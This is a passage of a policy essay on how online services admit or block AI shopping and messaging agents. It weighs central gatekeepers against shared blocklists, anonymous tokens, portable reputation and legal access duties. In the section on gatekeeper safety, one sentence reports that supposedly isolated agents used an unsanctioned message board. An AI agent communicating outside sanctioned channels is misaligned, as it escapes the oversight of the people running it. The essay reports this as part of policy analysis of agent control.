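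Neely (2026), an adviser on technology strategy, argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that open standards seldom collect fees themselves, and that the money goes to whoever controls the points around them. Neely asks who sets the default permissions, who can change them, and whether an uncertified agent can still get through. Shopify's part in Poppy shows why these questions matter. Shopify opened every shop on its platform to agents with one decision, and it could shut them out the same way.

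### Whether closure is coming before spam

None of these restrictions followed a known flood of unwanted messages from agents. Meta and Cloudflare cite heavy traffic, while Amazon mainly cites what an attacker might do. The restrictions could still be justified, because a company that remembers email spam has good reason to act before a flood arrives. But Amazon's request that Meta remove its site entirely, and Meta's exclusion of a whole class of assistants, go further than early caution requires.

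The restricted agents also differ from spammers, who write to strangers. Comet and Muse visit Amazon on behalf of people who already have accounts there. The dispute is over who controls an existing customer, so conflicts over ad blockers and Google Talk's departure from an open chat network are closer precedents than spam. An A2A agent that receives requests from unknown companies is much more like an early mail server.

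Both patterns could therefore develop at once. Amazon can refuse agents because most shoppers will still come to its site themselves. A small hotel that refuses them may lose bookings to a competitor, so it has to admit unfamiliar agents and will need defences against abusive ones. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that retailers' policies already vary. EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026) says that Walmart planned to introduce "Agent Profiles" in November. Amazon and Walmart face much the same kinds of fraud, so fraud alone can't explain why Amazon blocks Muse while Walmart is helping to write the rules with Muse's owner.

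These cases can't show how common closure is, because disputes between famous companies are more likely to make the news than a small business that admits every agent. The cases also concern shopping websites more than A2A. But they do show that large companies can and will close a channel for reasons other than spam. The account in which abuse leads to identity checks, and those checks lead to gatekeepers, omits these other reasons.

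### What a few gatekeepers could do for safety

If a few companies decided which agents to admit, their most obvious advantage would be speed in stopping abusive agents. Suppose a hijacked agent sends 100 requests an hour to each of 1,000 shops. If one gatekeeper cuts it off after ten minutes, the shops receive about 17,000 requests in total. If each shop has to notice the problem itself and takes a day, they receive 2.4 million.

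A gatekeeper can also make somebody answerable for an agent's actions. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them as they work and logging their actions, so that investigators could find out who was responsible for harm. A gatekeeper could require these measures for entry, along with a deposit against losses. Without such requirements, the airline in the example of Alice's flight might know only that a travel company had sent the request.

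Responsibility also covers an agent's duties to its own user. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* describes a discussion centred on authorisation, evaluation and the duty of loyalty, which would require an agent to serve its user's interests. A shop can check whether a customer authorised a purchase, but it has no reason to check whether the customer's agent found the best price. If the shop also decided which agents to admit, it might well favour those that searched less thoroughly for low prices.

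When fewer companies handle agent traffic, each one also sees more of the attacks. AP2, the project behind Google's payment protocol for agents, argues that if every large retailer and payment company builds a separate system, nobody can collect the common signals needed to fight fraud across all of them. AP2 uses this argument for sharing information to support an open protocol. It supports a single gatekeeper only if companies won't share what they see in any other way, and competitors often won't.

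*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned, makes the best general case for some shared control. It distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents' owners can assume. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent, as Instinct does in its own network. In a federated system, several organisations agree on rules, and each gives up control of the whole. In an open environment, there is no central authority, and failures can spread through whole populations of agents.

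Reid and colleagues find that effective controls move further beyond any single organisation's reach at each stage. A company can switch off its own faulty agent but not a stranger's, so the harm from a stranger's agent continues unless someone else can switch it off. Their framework doesn't require this to be a private company. A group of operators or a public regulator could do the job, as the FCC partly does for American telephone calls.

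All of this applies only to traffic that goes through an admission check. Agents can also communicate outside any protocol. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board.

### One failure that reaches everyone

A gatekeeper's mistakes can affect every site it protects. Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, for example, began in the system that tells bots from people. According to the company, a file used by that system doubled in size, exceeded a limit and crashed the software that carried its customers' traffic. Sites including ChatGPT and X became unavailable. Some of Cloudflare's machines kept carrying traffic but scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people.

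Three hypothetical cases show how concentration changes the risk. In the first, 100 gatekeepers each admit agents to 1 per cent of the world's shops, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in any year. In the second, a single gatekeeper with the same chance of a breach admits agents to all the shops. In the third, the single gatekeeper has better security, which lowers its chance of a breach to 0.2 per cent a year.

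| | 100 independent gatekeepers | One of the same quality | One that is five times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 63% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average share of shops exposed in a year | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance that every shop is exposed | Almost zero | 1% | 0.2% |

The single gatekeeper of equal quality exposes the same number of shops on average as the 100 gatekeepers, but all the damage comes in one bad year. The safer single gatekeeper reduces average harm by four fifths, with a one-in-500 chance of exposing every shop. Whether it is the better choice depends on how the damage adds up. If 100 breached shops suffer 100 times as much damage as one, the safer gatekeeper is better. If a breach everywhere at once would also stop payments or overwhelm the people repairing it, spreading the risk may be better. The figures for 100 gatekeepers assume that they fail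 independently, which they wouldn't if they all bought the same software.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, treats network effects as one of the main sources of danger among agents, because errors can spread between connected agents and similar agents can fail together. A dominant gatekeeper would add another component that agents share. It might also make agents more alike by leading developers to build them around the same entry test.

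Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, published as RFC 9518, makes a broader case against concentration. It defines centralisation as a state in which one party or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or profit from an internet function. Nottingham accepts that some functions need central coordination, such as ensuring that no two parties own the same domain name. Admitting agents doesn't need it, because one shop can admit Muse and another refuse it without breaking anything, whereas mail to a domain with two owners would have no clear destination.

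Gatekeepers can profit from what they observe even if they never block anybody. Neely points out that whoever sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see, and could use them to set prices or target adverts. A gatekeeper that required names would also end anonymous visits. People whose agents are comparing clinics or divorce lawyers may have good reasons to stay anonymous, as may a journalist checking whether a shop charges everyone the same price.

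The conflict of interest is sharpest when the gatekeeper owns a competing agent, as Meta does on WhatsApp and Amazon does in its shop. The gatekeeper can describe almost any exclusion as a security measure, and outsiders can't see the evidence. A rival may be unable to prove it is safe, because the proof would have to come from working on the site that has shut it out. Large mail providers had less of this conflict. Google judged other people's mail while running its own mail service, but it gained little from rejecting a bakery's newsletter.

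Gatekeeping improves safety, probably most for agents that can spend money. But most of the benefit comes from sharing information and revoking access quickly, and neither requires the gatekeeper to own agents or set its rules in private. It is therefore worth testing arrangements that keep shared information and quick revocation but limit gatekeepers' ownership of agents and private rule-setting as much as possible.

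### Anonymous vouching and small payments

Galilee and colleagues expect anonymous tokens, which let one site vouch for a visitor to another, to let legitimate agents in with less friction. Because a shop that suffers a loss may be unable to trace the visitor, tokens fit best on the lowest of Poppy's steps. A hotel could accept an anonymous token from an agent searching for rooms, but ask for a sign-in before showing a reservation. An unknown agent could then do little harm, even if someone had bought its token from a token farm.

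Tokens could also bring the gatekeepers back if most shops accepted them only from Google, Apple and Meta. Researchers could monitor this by counting the issuers each shop accepts and measuring the share of tokens that come from the largest few. Shops could keep a slower entrance for visitors without a token.

A payment can serve as that entrance. Galilee and colleagues give the example of a non-profit that blocks visitors who exceed its request limit but lets them pay to continue. The visitor needs no reputation and perhaps no name, since Manic reports that identity is optional with Cloudflare's wallets. This works for reading pages, where the main harm is the cost of serving them, but it would not stop someone who expects to steal $500 from each agent that follows a false instruction.

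### Shared blocklists with appeals

Operators who want to revoke an agent's access quickly without relying on a single gatekeeper could share a blocklist of agents, as mail server operators did with network addresses. Each operator would choose which lists to use, so no list could by itself shut an agent out of every service. But an error in a popular list could shut an agent out of nearly all of them.

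Suppose 100,000 agents are active and 1 per cent of them are abusive. An automatic detector catches 95 per cent of the abusive agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 950 abusive agents and 990 honest ones. More than half of the flagged agents would be honest, because honest agents are so much more common.

Appeals could get most of the honest agents off the list. If every listed agent's owner appealed, and reviewers cleared 90 per cent of the honest agents and 5 per cent of the abusive ones, the list would shrink to about 900 abusive agents and 99 honest ones. At half an hour each, the 1,940 appeals would take one person about six months of full-time work. An abuser who returned under a new name could appeal again and lengthen the queue. Charging for appeals would discourage repeat appeals, but it would bring back the paid removals that Lewis and Sergeant condemned.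 A refundable deposit might be a fair compromise, provided the list's operator didn't decide alone who got the money back.

Disputes over email suggest other rules. Operators should tell an agent's owner why they listed it and set a deadline for answering the owner, and entries should expire unless new evidence appears. A listed agent could also face closer checks before being refused. For example, a shop might let it search but not buy, which would do less harm to honest agents waiting for an answer.

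A list for agents would also need to separate attacks from breaches of a company's terms. Amazon calls Muse unauthorised, which is true under its own rules. If Amazon could put Muse on a shared security list for that reason, other shops might block it without realising that the dispute was partly about advertising. The list should record what the agent did, such as submitting false orders, and each site should decide which agents to allow.

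### Reputation that travels with an agent

A good record at one company could also help an agent get into another. Walmart might sign a statement that an agent had completed 10,000 orders and that customers had disputed 0.5 per cent of them. A smaller shop could verify the signature and admit the agent without studying its conduct from scratch. Agents would then depend less on any one gatekeeper, because they could take their records elsewhere.

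Owners will share only the good portable records. The owner of an agent that cheated at Walmart can withhold that record and make the agent look new, so shops would still distrust newcomers, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. Portable records mostly help honest agents that are already established, and do little for a company launching its first agent.

Companies would need a reason to write these statements. Walmart gains nothing by helping a rival shop admit good agents, and doing so would reveal something about its own sales. Payment companies are better placed, since they already see purchases and disputes at many shops. But if every shop relied on Stripe's or Visa's records, an agent that used another way to pay would have no record, which is one of the dangers Neely raises. The statements would also have the same forgery problems as public ratings, unless shops accepted them only from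 companies with something to lose by lying.

### Duties to admit outsiders

Tokens, lists and records help only if companies choose to use them, and none would oblige Amazon to admit Muse, though a law could. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller ones on request. It also lets the large service take security measures if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The duty covers messages between people, so it doesn't settle whether a rival's AI assistant may operate on WhatsApp.

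A similar duty for agents would work best if it applied only to companies that many agents need to reach. A small hotel should remain free to refuse any agent, because agents can book elsewhere. A company with the duty would publish its security tests, apply them to its own agent and give reasons when an agent failed. If Amazon is concerned about prompt injection, it could set a limit on how often attacks succeed in independent tests, where the attacks keep changing, and admit agents that stay below that limit.

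In an emergency, the company would also need to block an agent before anyone had reviewed the evidence. A regulator could let such a block run for a few days and then require the company to justify it. That would preserve most of the speed of a single gatekeeper while making it harder for the company to keep out a competitor indefinitely on a vague suspicion.

Such a law would have to specify who pays when an admitted agent makes a mistake. It would be hard to defend making a shop accept a stranger's agent and then pay for that agent's mistakes. Private arrangements already cover some losses. According to PPC Land, Stripe's Link includes free protection for lost or damaged goods and guaranteed returns on eligible purchases made through Muse. A rule could require similar protection from any agent that claims a right of entry, though a small developer would find it much harder to afford than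 Meta would.

Legal duties also take effect slowly. The Digital Markets Act came into force in November 2022, and WhatsApp announced its first two outside messaging services in Europe three years later. By contrast, Poppy went from announcement to version 1.0 in under six weeks. If a regulator specified the technical details of access, they would probably be out of date by the time the rule took effect, so it would do better to require equal treatment and leave the choice of protocol open.
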